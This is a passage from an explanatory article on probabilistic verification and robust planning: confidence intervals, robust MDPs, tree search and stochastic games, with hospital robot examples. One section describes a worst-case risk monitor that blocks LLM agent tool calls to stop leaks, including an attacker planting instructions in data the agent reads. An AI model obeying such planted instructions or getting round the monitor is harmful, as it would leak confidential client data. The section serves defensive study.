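The clinic can get an answer much sooner by choosing a service whose failure rate is well below the limit. If an alternative alarm service fails twice in 200 calls, the Clopper–Pearson interval ends at 0.036, well below the limit. A serious breakdown is also quick to confirm, since ten failures in 100 calls give an interval that starts at 0.049. Run-time checking is therefore a good way to tell good services from bad ones, but a poor way to confirm a margin as thin as the one in the example. When the margin is thin, the planner can treat every rate in the interval as possible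 and choose a policy that copes with the worst of them.

Test calls are another way to get more data. One a minute would produce about 49,000 in 34 days. But if the service goes down for an hour, the system records 60 failures from a single event, so the calls provide less information than 49,000 independent calls would. Test calls also measure the service's performance at random times, which may differ from its performance when patients need it.

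All four intervals assume that the failure rate stays the same while the calls accumulate. Suppose the clinic has 10,000 calls on record with a failure rate of 4%, and the rate then jumps to 6%. The average over the whole record passes 0.0417 only after about 950 more calls, which is three months at ten a day. If the system looks only at the last 500 calls, the average passes 0.0417 after about 45 more calls. But even if the rate stays at 4%, about 44% of windows this short will wrongly show a violation.

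Gerasimou and Zhao list several methods other researchers have developed for estimating rates that change over time. An ageing factor gives older observations less weight. If each new call reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 1%, the estimate is about as precise as a plain average over the last 200 calls, however long the system runs. Adaptive filters reduce the noise in the estimates, and interval versions of Bayesian learning report a range instead of a single value.

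Change-point detectors look for the moment when a rate changed by comparing how well the record fits a single rate with how well it fits one rate before some moment and another afterwards. How long this takes depends largely on the size of the change. Suppose the old rate and the possible new one are both known, and the detector reports a change only when the odds reach 1,000 to 1. Detecting a jump from 4% to 6% then takes about 1,500 calls on average, while detecting a jump from 4% to 40% takes about 11. In practice, the new rate isn't known in advance, so detection will usually take longer.

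For the medical system, therefore, no method can both confirm the thin margin and follow a rate that changes from month to month. Confirming the margin takes tens of thousands of calls while the rate stays constant, and ten alarms a day provide only about 300 calls a month.

### Models that depend on each other

In the medical system, the software can measure each failure rate separately. In other systems, a figure in one model depends on the result of another model. *Verification and External Parameter Inference for Stochastic World Models* (Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues, 2025) presents ULTIMATE, a program that handles these dependencies. The user supplies several models and states whether each unknown figure comes from another model, from logs or run-time measurements, or from a value fixed in advance. ULTIMATE then works out the order in which to solve the models.

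The main example is a robot arm that helps a person with limited mobility put on a coat. One model gives the probability that the arm picks up the coat within 90 seconds. Two more models describe a camera system that assesses whether the person is comfortable. A model of the dressing process uses these results to determine whether the robot should work quickly or slowly.

Sometimes the dependence runs in both directions. In another of their examples, a motion sensor detects more in bright light, while a smart lamp sets its brightness according to what the sensor has detected. Suppose the sensor detects an object with probability 0.9 in bright light and 0.5 in dim light, and the light is bright with probability 0.2 + 0.6d, where d is the overall detection probability. Then

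d = 0.5 + 0.4 × (0.2 + 0.6d)

which gives d ≈ 0.76. For simple Markov chains, ULTIMATE derives such equations automatically and solves them. When it cannot derive a formula, it tries different values and searches for those that make the models agree. Across five case studies, checking a property took between 0.03 and 3.1 seconds on a laptop, fast enough for many run-time uses.

Most of the figures listed for the case studies were fixed in advance, so the tests are better evidence of ULTIMATE's speed than of how it handles changing data. Equations for mutually dependent models can also have more than one solution, and the proof that the method is correct relies on the solver finding the relevant one.

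The models also pass each other single numbers, which don't show whether problems tend to occur together. In a dark room, for example, the arm may be more likely to drop the coat and the camera more likely to misjudge the person's mood, but the dressing model receives only one overall probability for each.

### Failures that happen together

The same problem affects the medical system's formula. Multiplying 0.12 by 0.04 is correct only if the alarm service is no more likely to fail when an analysis needs it than at other times. Suppose the engineers measured the 0.04 with test calls at random times. A heatwave could make many patients ill and overload the alarm service on the same afternoon. In the worst case, every outage would coincide with an analysis that requires an alarm. P would then be 0.04, eight times the limit, even though both measured rates were correct.

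In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026), Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues at Google DeepMind and elsewhere calculate this kind of worst case for language-model agents, which are AI assistants that call software tools. They run the calculation before each tool call to decide whether to allow it.

In one example, a company forbids its agent to send outside services anything based on messages about a confidential client. A user has sent two messages, and a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, puts the probability that they refer to the client at 0.45 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The agent now wants to send both to an outside service. A simple filter that blocks any message with a probability of 0.5 or more lets both through. But the rule is broken if either message refers to the client. If the two are independent, the probability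 of that is

1 − 0.55 × 0.75 = 0.5875

If the two messages never both refer to the client, the probability that at least one does is 0.45 + 0.25 = 0.70. If the second refers to the client only when the first does, the probability is 0.45. The classifier's two figures are consistent with both cases, so the lowest safe upper bound is 0.70. This exceeds the risk limit of 0.5 for the whole action, so the agent may not send the messages. The action may be blocked even though its risk is within the limit, since the true probability could be as low as 0.45.

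### Finding the worst case

For longer tasks, Solko-Breslin and colleagues find the worst case with a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose goal and constraints are all linear in the unknowns. In their example, file a is sensitive with probability 0.9 and file b with probability 0.2. The agent runs a redaction tool on a, joins the result to b and emails it to an outsider. The tool fails to remove sensitive material with probability 0.1. The email leaks sensitive material if b is sensitive, or if a is sensitive and the redaction fails.

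Three facts matter here, and each is either true or false, so there are eight possible combinations, or worlds. The unknowns are the probabilities μ(w) of the worlds w:

maximise Σ μ(w) over the worlds w in which the email leaks

The probabilities must be at least 0 and add up to 1. The worlds in which a is sensitive must add up to 0.9, those in which b is sensitive to 0.2, and those in which redaction fails to 0.1. One solution uses four of the worlds:

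| a is sensitive | b is sensitive | redaction fails | email leaks | probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.1 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.2 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.6 |
| no | no | no | no | 0.1 |

The probability of a leak is 0.30. Assuming independence gives 0.272, so a company that blocks anything with a risk of 30% or more would let the email through. The gap can be much larger, for example when an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on a file. A tool that misses a name the first time will probably miss it the second time too, so the risk that both runs fail may still be 0.1, whereas assuming independence gives 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01.

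The linear programme is exact, but the number of worlds doubles with every additional fact, so 30 facts give more than a billion worlds. Solko-Breslin and colleagues therefore use a semidefinite relaxation, a smaller problem whose answer can be too high but never too low. It keeps one probability for each fact and one for each pair of facts, rather than one for every world. With 30 facts, that makes 465 probabilities.

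Single and pair probabilities are enough to express the rules. The probability that the redacted copy of a is still sensitive is the pair probability of "a is sensitive" and "redaction fails". The probability that the joined file is sensitive is the sum of the probabilities that each of its two parts is sensitive, minus the pair probability that both are. If a rule has more than two inputs, the team splits it into steps by adding intermediate facts.

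The numbers must also be consistent with one another. The method arranges them in a square table, or matrix, and requires it to be positive semidefinite. This means that if each fact counts as 1 when true and 0 when false, any weighted sum of the facts and a constant has an average square of at least zero. Every table produced by a real probability distribution meets this condition, but so do some tables that no distribution could produce. The relaxation searches all the tables that meet it, so it cannot miss the true worst case, but it may find a worse one that is impossible. If engineers know that two errors are independent or tend to occur together, they can add this as a constraint and get a tighter bound.

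### How well the bound works

The team tested the method with risk limits of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on tasks from two collections: Intercode-NL2Bash, which has sequences of computer commands, and ATBench, which has records of agents using tools. The correct decision was to block an action whenever its worst-case risk, calculated with the exact linear programme, was above the limit. The relaxation blocked every such action in both collections, and at most 1.7% of its blocks were unnecessary (in ATBench, with a limit of 0.8). A decision took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average, compared with 1 and 7 seconds for Praline, an earlier program that also allows for linked failures. On a third set of tasks, about security flaws in compiled software, Praline was about six times faster.

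The perfect blocking record follows from the proof that the bound is never too low. The experiments also show that the bound is rarely much too high and is quick to compute, at least for small tasks. The team left out tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact programme could not handle them. They also generated the classifier and redaction probabilities for both collections at random, and added their own final data-sharing step to the Intercode tasks. The results therefore show how closely the relaxation matches the exact worst case, but not how many real leaks it would prevent.

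A method that assumed independence blocked only 60% to 70% of the Intercode actions it should have blocked. Most of that shortfall came from how the method chose probabilities, not from assuming independence. The team gave each probability as a range, and this method picked values from anywhere in the range, while the relaxation allowed for the top. When the team used the top of the range for both, the independence method blocked 83% to 96%.

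Assuming independence can also make a system too cautious. When the team specified that sensitive files tend to occur together, the true worst case became less severe, because several sensitive files in one email cause only one leak. With the strongest links and a limit of 0.2, about 40% of the independence method's blocks were unnecessary, compared with about 2% for the relaxation, which took the links into account.

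### What the bound takes for granted

The bound depends on the accuracy of the failure rates used to compute it. Solko-Breslin and colleagues suggest that engineers test each tool on examples with known answers and use the upper end of a Clopper–Pearson interval as its failure rate. For the redaction tool, 29 tests without a failure are enough to show with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 0.1. But each tool's interval has its own data-error probability, δ. With 20 tools at δ = 0.05 each, the chance that at least one interval is wrong could be as high as 1. To keep that chance to at most 0.05, the engineers would have to use δ = 0.0025 for each tool.

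The team also assumes that an attacker cannot change how often the tools fail. The attacker may know the tools, the rules and the failure rates, and may plant instructions in the data that the agent reads, but may not write a document that causes the redaction tool to miss its contents. According to the paper, this assumption would be reasonable if the tools receive input only from trusted sources or can withstand the changes an attacker can make. The team didn't test whether real tools meet either condition. If an attacker could make redaction fail every time, the worst-case risk in the two-file example would rise from 0.30 to 1.

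Worst-case bounds can become too high to be useful on long tasks, even without an attacker. If an agent combines 50 files, each with a 2% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case probability that the result is sensitive is 50 × 0.02 = 1. If the files were independent, it would be 0.64. A bound of 1 blocks every action, and if the system asked users to approve each one instead, they would soon learn to click "yes" without reading. Better information about how the files are related could lower the bound.

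The method also needs a rule for how each tool handles sensitive data. The rule for copying a file, for example, is that the copy is as sensitive as the original. Such rules are easy to write for simple commands, but no one can write them in advance for the programs that many agents write and run themselves.

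## Planning against a set of possible models

Suppose a planner can use either of two services that do the same job. Service A has succeeded in 90 of 100 calls and service B in 880 of 1,000. On the estimates alone, 0.90 against 0.88, A is the better choice. But A's record is much shorter, so its true success rate could be a good deal lower. With δ = 0.05, Hoeffding's inequality gives

A: 0.90 ± √(ln(40) / 200), so at least 0.764

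B: 0.88 ± √(ln(40) / 2,000), so at least 0.837

and a planner that wants the strongest guarantee picks B. Clopper–Pearson intervals are narrower, with lower ends of 0.824 and 0.858, but they favour B too.

If every success rate was equally plausible before the first call, A still has about a two-thirds probability of being the better service. By choosing B, the planner probably gives up a little performance, but it avoids the risk that A is much worse than its record.

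### Robust MDPs

A robust MDP applies the same idea to a sequence of decisions. It has the states and actions of an ordinary MDP, but each action in each state comes with a set of possible distributions over the next state. In an interval MDP, the most common kind, each transition probability has a lower and an upper limit, and the set contains every distribution within those limits.

To find a policy's robust value, researchers imagine an opponent, called nature, who picks the distribution that hurts the planner most. If the true model is in the set, the policy will do at least as well in reality as it does against nature. Robust value iteration finds the policy with the highest robust value by adding a minimum to the ordinary equation:

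p(s) = max over actions a of min over P in U(s, a) of Σ P(s′) × p(s′)

where U(s, a) is the uncertainty set for action a in state s.

Suppose the hospital robot's records support these intervals:

| Action | to *delivered* | back to *waiting* | to *failed* |
|---|---|---|---|
| request the lift | 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.04 to 0.12 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| take the ramp | 0.955 to 0.965 | 0 | 0.035 to 0.045 |

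*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, describes how to solve the inner minimisation by sorting. For the lift, the next states from worst to best are *failed*, with value 0, *waiting*, with some value p, and *delivered*, with value 1. Each state first gets its lower limit, which uses 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.85 = 0.90 of the probability. The remaining 0.10 goes to the worst state first. *Failed* takes 0.04, which brings it to its upper limit of 0.05. *Waiting* takes the other 0.06, which brings it to 0.10, and *delivered* stays at 0.85.

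The lift is therefore worth 0.85 + 0.10p in the worst case, and the ramp 0.955. The calculation starts at p = 0, where the ramp is better, so p becomes 0.955. The lift is then worth 0.9455, which is still less than the ramp, so the calculation stops. The robust policy takes the ramp and guarantees 0.955. A robot that always requests the lift has a robust value of only 0.85 / 0.90 ≈ 0.944, which is below the hospital's target of 0.95, even though the lift is better under the estimates alone, at 0.978 compared with 0.96 for the ramp.

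The worst distribution depends on the requirement. If the hospital wanted to limit the average number of lift requests per trip, the worst distribution would have the highest allowed no-answer rate, 0.12, which gives 1/0.88 ≈ 1.14 requests. For the delivery probability, the worst distribution had a no-answer rate of only 0.10, because outright failures reduce that probability more. Both bounds apply to the real lift, even though no single model produces both.

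The shape of the set also matters. Some planners limit the total error of a distribution instead of the error in each probability. If the lift's probabilities may differ from the estimates of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02 by at most 0.10 in total, then in the worst case 0.05 moves from *delivered* to *failed*. The resulting probabilities are 0.85, 0.08 and 0.07, the same as those of the deteriorated lift service in the earlier example, so the value is 0.924.

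When the transition probabilities in one state can vary independently of those in other states, the best robust policy needs neither memory nor randomness. *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs* (Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) extends this to tasks such as repeatedly returning to the charger, and calculates the exact worst-case probability of fulfilling them. For these tasks, the planner has to remember only its progress on the task.

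A robust plan can also allow more than one action in a state. *Optimization-Based Robust Permissive Synthesis for Interval MDPs* (Huynh, Parker and Feng, 2025) gives a method for finding the largest set of actions from which any choice meets the requirement under every model in the set. In the paper's example, a robot can move to its goal in one fast step or two slower ones. With every probability uncertain by 0.1 and a required success rate of 0.65, only the fast action is allowed. If the uncertainty falls to 0.05, or the requirement to 0.6, the robot may use either. Better data can therefore allow a planner more actions as well as a better guarantee.

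### Sharing out the error probability

Each of the two Hoeffding intervals for A and B is wrong with probability up to 0.05. A robust value is only safe if all the intervals in the model are right at the same time, so the usual method divides δ equally among the transitions. The chance that at least one interval is wrong is then at most δ. For services A and B, dividing δ = 0.05 has this effect:

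| Intervals that must all hold | Lower end for A | Lower end for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.764 | 0.837 |
| 2 | 0.752 | 0.833 |
| 1,000 | 0.670 | 0.807 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.604 | 0.786 |

The widening slows because δ appears inside a logarithm. In a model with 1,000 transitions, A would need about 287 calls instead of 100 to get an interval as narrow as the one it had alone.

Engineers can reduce the number of shares. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) assigns no share to transitions that are certain. If engineers know that several transitions have the same probability, for example because every lift in the building runs the same software, they can pool the counts and estimate one interval for all of them.

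Uneven data are usually a bigger problem than the division of δ. A thousand trips provide a thousand observations of the first step, but perhaps three of a detour behind the kitchen. An action nobody has tried gets the interval from 0 to 1. Small errors also build up along a route. If each of ten steps has an estimated success probability of 0.99, the estimate for the whole route is 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904. If each step's estimate could be too high by 0.02, the guarantee drops to 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.737.

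### Learning the sets during operation

In *Robust Anytime Learning of Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Parker and colleagues (2022) put these steps into a loop. Their program starts with the set of possible transitions but almost no information about their probabilities, so it gives each uncertain probability the interval from 0.0001 to 0.9999. It then computes a robust policy and its robust value. If the value is too low, the program collects more data, updates the intervals and computes a new policy. An operator can stop it at any time and use the latest policy along with its guarantee.

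While it collects data, the program assumes the best model in the set instead of the worst. Between services A and B it would try A, since A's interval reaches up to 1. A planner that always acted on the worst case would keep using B and never test whether A is better. But an optimistic policy has no safety guarantee, so it is best suited to simulators and to actions whose failure does little harm, not to the hospital robot, which would be risking real blood samples.

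The program calculates new intervals in every round, so it must either divide δ among the rounds too or use confidence sequences, which are intervals that hold at all sample sizes at once. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) takes the second approach. Running fewer rounds also helps. The program of Suilen and colleagues ends a round only when the count for some action or transition has doubled, so any one count can end only about 20 rounds in its first million observations.

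The program can use Hoeffding intervals or a Bayesian alternative designed for changing conditions. The Bayesian version treats the current interval as if it came from a certain number of past observations. When new data contradict the interval, the program lowers that number, so the interval moves faster and can leave its old range. The team also caps the number so that a long record cannot outweigh recent data.

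In one experiment, an agent had to get to the end of a chain of 30 states, and each failed step sent it back to the start. Partway through, the transition probabilities changed so that the best action became the worst. Only the Bayesian intervals led to the best policy both before and after the change. The experiment left out Hoeffding intervals because their guarantee doesn't hold once the probabilities change. But the Bayesian intervals have no data-error probability, so an operator has to choose between intervals that adapt to change and intervals with a proven error rate that assumes the probabilities stay fixed. In the other experiments, the robust values were usually below the policies' real performance.

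### Environments nobody has seen yet

This loop learns about a single environment, but a manufacturer that sells robots to many hospitals would like to guarantee how they will perform at the next one. Parker points out two unknowns in this case: how environments differ, and the transition probabilities within each one, which engineers know only from a limited number of runs.

Suppose the manufacturer has run one fixed policy in 300 randomly chosen hospitals. Its engineers compute intervals and a robust value for each hospital, and the lowest of the 300 values is 0.93. The formula for test deliveries without a failure, (1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ δ, also works when n counts hospitals instead of deliveries. For n = 300 and δ = 0.01 it gives ε ≈ 0.015. If the intervals are correct, the manufacturer can therefore say with 99% confidence that the policy delivers with probability at least 0.93 in all but about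 1.5% of hospitals. If there is at most a 0.01 chance that any interval is wrong, the overall confidence is at least 98%.

This guarantee is less strict than one that covers every model in a set, because it need not hold for a few very unusual hospitals. That is often sensible when some models are much more likely than others. But it requires that the next hospital comes from the same population as the first 300, and that the engineers chose the policy without using data from those 300.

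### Planning within a time budget

Robust value iteration calculates a value for every state, which takes too long if there are millions of states and the robot has to act within a fraction of a second. Monte Carlo tree search simulates only futures that start from the current state. It adds them to a tree one at a time and runs most of its simulations on the actions that look promising. The tree leaves out most possible futures, and in a robust problem these may include the worst-case outcomes.

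The program in *Scalable Robust MCTS with Anytime Deterministic Optimality Guarantees* (Massas and Indelman, 2026) tracks how much probability its tree leaves out. If an action's sampled outcomes have a total probability of 0.9, the program bounds the reward of the missing outcomes using the smallest and largest possible rewards, rather than scaling the 0.9 up to 1.

For example, suppose there are five steps left, and each earns a reward between 0 and 1. Under the model in the set that leads out of the tree most often, the run is still inside the tree with probability 1, 0.98, 0.95, 0.92 and 0.90 at the five steps. These add up to 4.75, so the omitted futures can contribute at most

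1 × (5 − 4.75) = 0.25

If the tree alone gives a robust value of 3.10, the full robust value must be between 3.10 and 3.35. These bounds are certain for the given uncertainty set, whereas the bounds from earlier planners of this kind hold only with high probability. The range can only shrink as the tree grows.

If the uncertainty sets are independent across states and actions, the program can calculate such a range for the best achievable value of each action. It drops an action once the top of its range is below the bottom of another's, and stops searching when only one is left. If time runs out first, it returns the action that looks best and its range.

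Massas and Indelman tested the planner on Frozen Lake, a simulated grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without slipping into holes. With 80 simulations per decision, it took 5 to 6 milliseconds whether the grid had a hundred cells or a million. An earlier robust planner's time rose from 2.1 milliseconds to 11.6 seconds, because its calculations involve every state. In another test, the agent slipped 5% of the time, but the planners assumed rates of up to 60%. Looking 11 steps ahead, the new planner still achieved close to the maximum reward when it assumed 50%, while the others did much worse. At 60%, its reward also fell, because the uncertainty set was so large that the policy became overcautious.

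With 100 or 200 simulations, the planner often proved that its chosen action was the best in about half or more of its decisions. With 500 or 1,000, it did so for nearly every decision in most settings.

These results depend on the researchers knowing the true slip rate and making each uncertainty set just large enough to include it, which nobody can do for a real lift. The proof that an action is best covers only the steps the planner looks ahead, not the whole trip. A fixed number of simulations keeps the decision time constant, but the tree covers less of the probability when more outcomes are possible, so the bounds become looser.

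### One unknown behind several steps

Robust value iteration assumes that the worst-case model can be chosen separately for each state and action. Sets of models that allow this are called rectangular. In reality, the same unknown often affects several steps, so the choices are not independent.

Suppose a hospital's only porter spends a share p of the day downstairs, and nobody knows more than that p is between 0.4 and 0.6. A delivery succeeds if the porter is downstairs to load the robot and, much later, upstairs to unload it. The probability of success is p(1 − p), which is lowest at either end of the range:

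0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24

Robust value iteration lets nature use p = 0.4 for the loading and p = 0.6 for the unloading, so it reports

0.4 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.16

The lower figure is still a valid guarantee, but a hospital that requires 0.2 would reject a plan that meets its requirement.

One remedy is to use the shared unknowns when learning the intervals. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (Schnitzer, Abate and Parker, 2026) uses a Mars rover as its main example. The rover receives commands over two unreliable satellite channels, and the chance that a command arrives depends on the rover's position. Suppose that at one position the chance is the average of the two channels' reliabilities, and the data put it between 0.70 and 0.80. At another position only the first channel matters, and the data put the chance between 0.85 and 0.95. The second channel's reliability must then be between 2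 × 0.70 − 0.95 = 0.45 and 2 × 0.80 − 0.85 = 0.75. The planner can use this interval for positions that rely on the second channel, even if the rover has never visited them.

Accounting for shared unknowns can make the bounds much tighter. One test used 100,000 runs of a simulated rover task with about 192,000 states, with bounds calculated at 99.9% confidence. Ordinary intervals, even with pooled counts, put the best policy's success probability between 0 and 0.797. Including the shared unknowns narrowed the range to between 0.488 and 0.515 and increased the calculation time from 92 to 115 seconds.

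This version still allows the same unknown to take different values in different states, so it would also give 0.16 for the porter. It helps by narrowing the ranges. If the data narrow p to between 0.48 and 0.52, the independent treatment gives 0.230 and the true worst case is 0.250, a much smaller gap.

Combining the data in this way can also reveal a mistake in the model. If data from a third position put the second channel's reliability between 0.80 and 0.90, no pair of reliabilities would fit all three intervals. Either the data are misleading, which has a probability of at most δ, or the engineers are wrong about how the channels affect the rover. The planner can then go back to the ordinary intervals. However, a wrong model may still fit the data, and a guarantee based on it could be false.

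Calculating the exact worst case for the dependent set is NP-hard in general, according to the survey by Suilen and colleagues, even if the policy is already fixed and the only task is to find its robust value. The best policy may also need memory and randomness. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore enlarge the set until it is easy to handle, which keeps the guarantee valid but makes it weaker. The tightest of their several versions requires each action's probabilities to fit a single set of values for the unknowns, but it timed out after two hours on the rover task.

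Even with independent sets, exact answers can be hard to compute. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, studied whether some policy can guarantee a given reward when later rewards count for less. A polynomial-time method for this would also have solved parity games in polynomial time, which was a well-known open problem at the time. This difficulty matters less in practice, because a standard algorithm runs in polynomial time if the rate at which later rewards lose value is fixed, and a close approximation is enough for most purposes.

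A milder kind of dependence arises when one unknown affects several actions in the same state. The guarantee then depends on whether the unknown's worst-case value can vary with the action the planner takes. In an example from the survey, two actions benefit from opposite values of the same unknown, and the planner can guarantee an expected reward of 55 if the value can vary with the action and 75 if it can't. A lift's failure rate doesn't depend on what the robot is about to do, so the higher figure is usually the right one for a service. Basic robust value iteration gives the lower figure.

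### Events missing from the model

In the robot's model, a lift request has three possible results. If the lift can also take the robot to a locked basement, the guarantee doesn't cover that event, however wide the intervals are. Suilen and colleagues assume that the planner knows which transitions are possible, and the sets that Massas and Indelman used in their tests never add an outcome that the planner's own model rules out.

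Many algorithms require every listed transition to have a probability above 0, because an interval that includes 0 can allow opposite results. Suppose a robot can request a lift as often as it likes, and each request succeeds with probability x or else changes nothing. If x is 0.0001, the robot will eventually get its lift with probability 1, but if x is 0, it never will.

Data alone cannot supply a complete list of possible transitions. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* explains that no finite sample can exclude a transition that is rare enough, so guarantees without a time limit are impossible in general unless the planner has more information. A robot with even a one-in-a-million chance per step of ending up in the basement would eventually end up there if it kept running.

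Many papers also assume that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability. *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for LTL Specifications* (2024) uses such a minimum to work out which transitions exist. If the minimum is 0.001, about 4,600 tries without seeing a particular transition exclude it with 99% confidence, because 0.999⁴⁶⁰⁰ ≈ 0.01. The planner can then solve a separate problem for each possible list of transitions, but *Solving Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) notes that the number of lists can grow exponentially. The minimum is also a domain assumption that data cannot confirm.

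For tasks that end soon, a simpler solution is to add an outcome called "anything else" and count it as a failure. If no unlisted outcome has occurred in 1,000 lift requests, the probability of one per request is at most 0.003 with 95% confidence. The robot makes little more than one request per trip, so adding this outcome lowers the guarantee by only about 0.003. This method works for rare, independent events, but not for a new building layout that affects every trip from Monday onwards.

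### Rates that change while the system runs

An uncertainty set can represent static or time-varying uncertainty. Under static uncertainty, the true probabilities are somewhere in the set and never change. Under time-varying uncertainty, they can differ at every step, as long as they stay in the set. In the porter example, the guarantee is 0.24 if p is fixed. If the porter's habits can change between loading and unloading, p can be 0.4 first and 0.6 later, so the correct guarantee is 0.16.

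A classic result covered in the survey shows that the two promises have the same robust value when the sets are independent across states and actions, the goal is to maximise total reward, and both sides choose based only on the current state. The robot's figure of 0.955 is an example, because it stays the same whether nature fixes its choice or changes it over time. Such a guarantee holds under any drift that stays within the intervals, which is an advantage of the pessimistic treatment. The survey also notes that papers on robust MDPs often don't say which kind of uncertainty they mean.

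The harder part is justifying the intervals. Suppose a service succeeds 80% of the time in busy hours and 100% of the time in quiet ones, with equal numbers of calls in each. After 10,000 calls, the Hoeffding interval is about 0.886 to 0.914. This interval describes the average well, but the true rate is outside it in every hour. To guarantee anything about each trip, the engineers need a set that includes the rates for individual hours. They could estimate those rates separately or get the provider to commit to a minimum. If the rate then leaves the set, the guarantee no longer applies, and this can't be detected from the robust value.

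### When the planner cannot see the state

Everything so far assumes that the planner knows which state it is in. Often it doesn't. If the lift service fails to answer, the robot can't tell whether the service is slow or out of order. Suppose it is out of order 2% of the time, and a working service fails to answer between 4% and 12% of requests. After one unanswered request, the probability that the service is out of order is

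0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.12) ≈ 0.15

if the higher rate is correct, and 0.34 if the lower one is. The uncertainty about the model becomes uncertainty about the current state, and it affects every later decision.

Planning with hidden states is hard even when all the probabilities are known. For tasks without a time limit, no algorithm can find the best policy in every case, and the robust version is at least as hard. Researchers therefore look for good policies instead of the best one, for example with convex optimisation or neural networks with memory. According to the survey, static and time-varying uncertainty can lead to different values when states are hidden, even for independent sets. A planner that relies on the lift not answering therefore has to specify whether the no-answer rate is fixed, because its guarantee may depend on this.

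## Guarantees when other agents choose their actions

Suppose the delivery robot has five minutes to reach the laboratory and can take the east corridor or the west one. Another company's cleaning robot works in the same corridors and slows it down. The table gives the delivery robot's probability of arriving on time.

| | cleaner in the east | cleaner in the west |
|---|---|---|
| deliver through the east | 0.5 | 0.9 |
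| deliver through the west | 0.8 | 0.6 |

In the hospital's records, the cleaner was in the east corridor on 70% of trips. A planner that uses this figure as a transition probability calculates the probability of arriving on time as 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.74 for the west corridor and 0.62 for the east, so it always sends the delivery robot west. But the robot opens automatic doors as it passes, and the cleaner's operator has programmed it to go where doors are open. Within weeks the cleaner is in the west corridor on nearly every trip, and the probability of arriving on time drops to 0.60. The new plan changed how often the cleaner is in each corridor, so more data from before the change wouldn't have helped.

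Instead of a fixed frequency, the planner can make an assumption about how the other agent chooses:

| Assumption | Promise | When the promise lapses |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case: the others may do anything the model allows | The result is at least v, whatever they do | Another agent has an action, or information, that the model leaves out |
| Equilibrium: everyone follows a joint plan that nobody can improve on by switching alone | Each agent gets the result the plan gives it | An agent departs from the plan, or has a different aim from the one in the model |
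| Learned type: the other agent keeps behaving as past observations suggest | A result against that behaviour, often well above the worst case | The agent changes its behaviour, or the observations were misleading |

### Turn-based and concurrent games

A stochastic game is an MDP with more than one player. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who picks the action there. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give the example of a human operator who tells a robot which way to go, and the robot then picks its speed. In a concurrent game, the players pick their actions at the same time without seeing each other's choices, and their combined actions determine the probabilities of the next states. A concurrent game is a better model of two robots approaching the same junction.

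One formula for such games, adapted from an example by Parker, is

⟨⟨robot1, robot3⟩⟩ P≥0.95 [ F (goal1 ∨ goal3) ]

It means that robots 1 and 3 have a joint strategy under which at least one of them reaches its goal with probability at least 0.95, whatever the other robots do. To require that both reach their goals, the engineers would write F goal1 ∧ F goal3 inside the brackets.

The software checks the formula by merging the robots into two players. One controls robots 1 and 3, and the other controls the rest. The guarantee therefore holds even if the other robots work together against these two. It also holds if the others learn from experience, because the formula covers every way of choosing actions based on the past. But it assumes that robots 1 and 3 can coordinate perfectly, so it may no longer hold if the connection between them fails.

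In a turn-based game, value iteration takes the maximum over actions in states where the planner's side chooses the action and the minimum in the other states. Value iteration needs an extra step in a concurrent game.

### Why the safe plan may be random

In the corridor example, if the delivery robot had to commit first and the cleaner could see its choice, the delivery robot could guarantee at most 0.6, by going west. If the cleaner had to commit first, the delivery robot could guarantee 0.8. When both choose at the same time, the delivery robot's best guarantee is between these two values.

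Let q be the probability that the delivery robot goes east. Its probability of arriving on time is

cleaner in the east: 0.5q + 0.8(1 − q) = 0.8 − 0.3q

cleaner in the west: 0.9q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.3q

Raising q lowers the first figure and raises the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Both are 0.7 at q = 1/3, so a robot that goes east on a random third of its trips arrives on time with probability 0.7 wherever the cleaner goes. No strategy can guarantee more, because if the cleaner picks each corridor half the time, the robot's probability of arriving on time is 0.7 on either route.

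The guarantee depends on the cleaner not knowing the delivery robot's choice in advance. If the robot used a predictable random-number generator and the cleaner always chose the same corridor as the robot, the probability would fall to 0.5/3 + 2 × 0.6/3 ≈ 0.57, which is lower than if the robot always went west.

The choice between a turn-based and a concurrent model can change the guarantee. In one of Parker's examples, two investors decide when to buy, and a market, treated as their opponent, decides whether to bar them. The turn-based model gave the market too much information about the investors' choices, and he describes its result as too pessimistic. The concurrent version gave more realistic results, with random investment strategies.

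In a longer game, each entry in the table is the expected value of the next state. The software has to solve one such table for every state in every round of value iteration, which Parker identifies as the main bottleneck. He reports that the games version of PRISM can solve concurrent games with about 3 million states when the players' aims are opposed, and about 2 million when it looks for equilibria. The number of states usually grows exponentially with the number of agents, so adding a few agents can exceed these limits.

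Kwiatkowska's *Advances and Challenges of Quantitative Verification and Synthesis for Cyber-Physical Systems* describes self-adaptive software that re-checks game models while it runs, as conditions change. The case studies cover defending a system against attack and managing sensor networks.

### A protocol that rewarded cheating

A microgrid is a neighbourhood that meets its own demand for electricity from local sources such as wind and solar power, so it has to avoid peaks in demand. Hildmann and Saffre proposed a protocol for this in which a manager contacts a random household at each time step. The household may have a job to run, such as a load of washing. The cost of running a job for one step equals the number of jobs running, so the total cost rises with the square of that number. If the cost is below an agreed limit, the household starts its job. Otherwise it starts the job with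 an agreed probability. In simulations, the protocol reduced peaks and costs as long as every household followed it.

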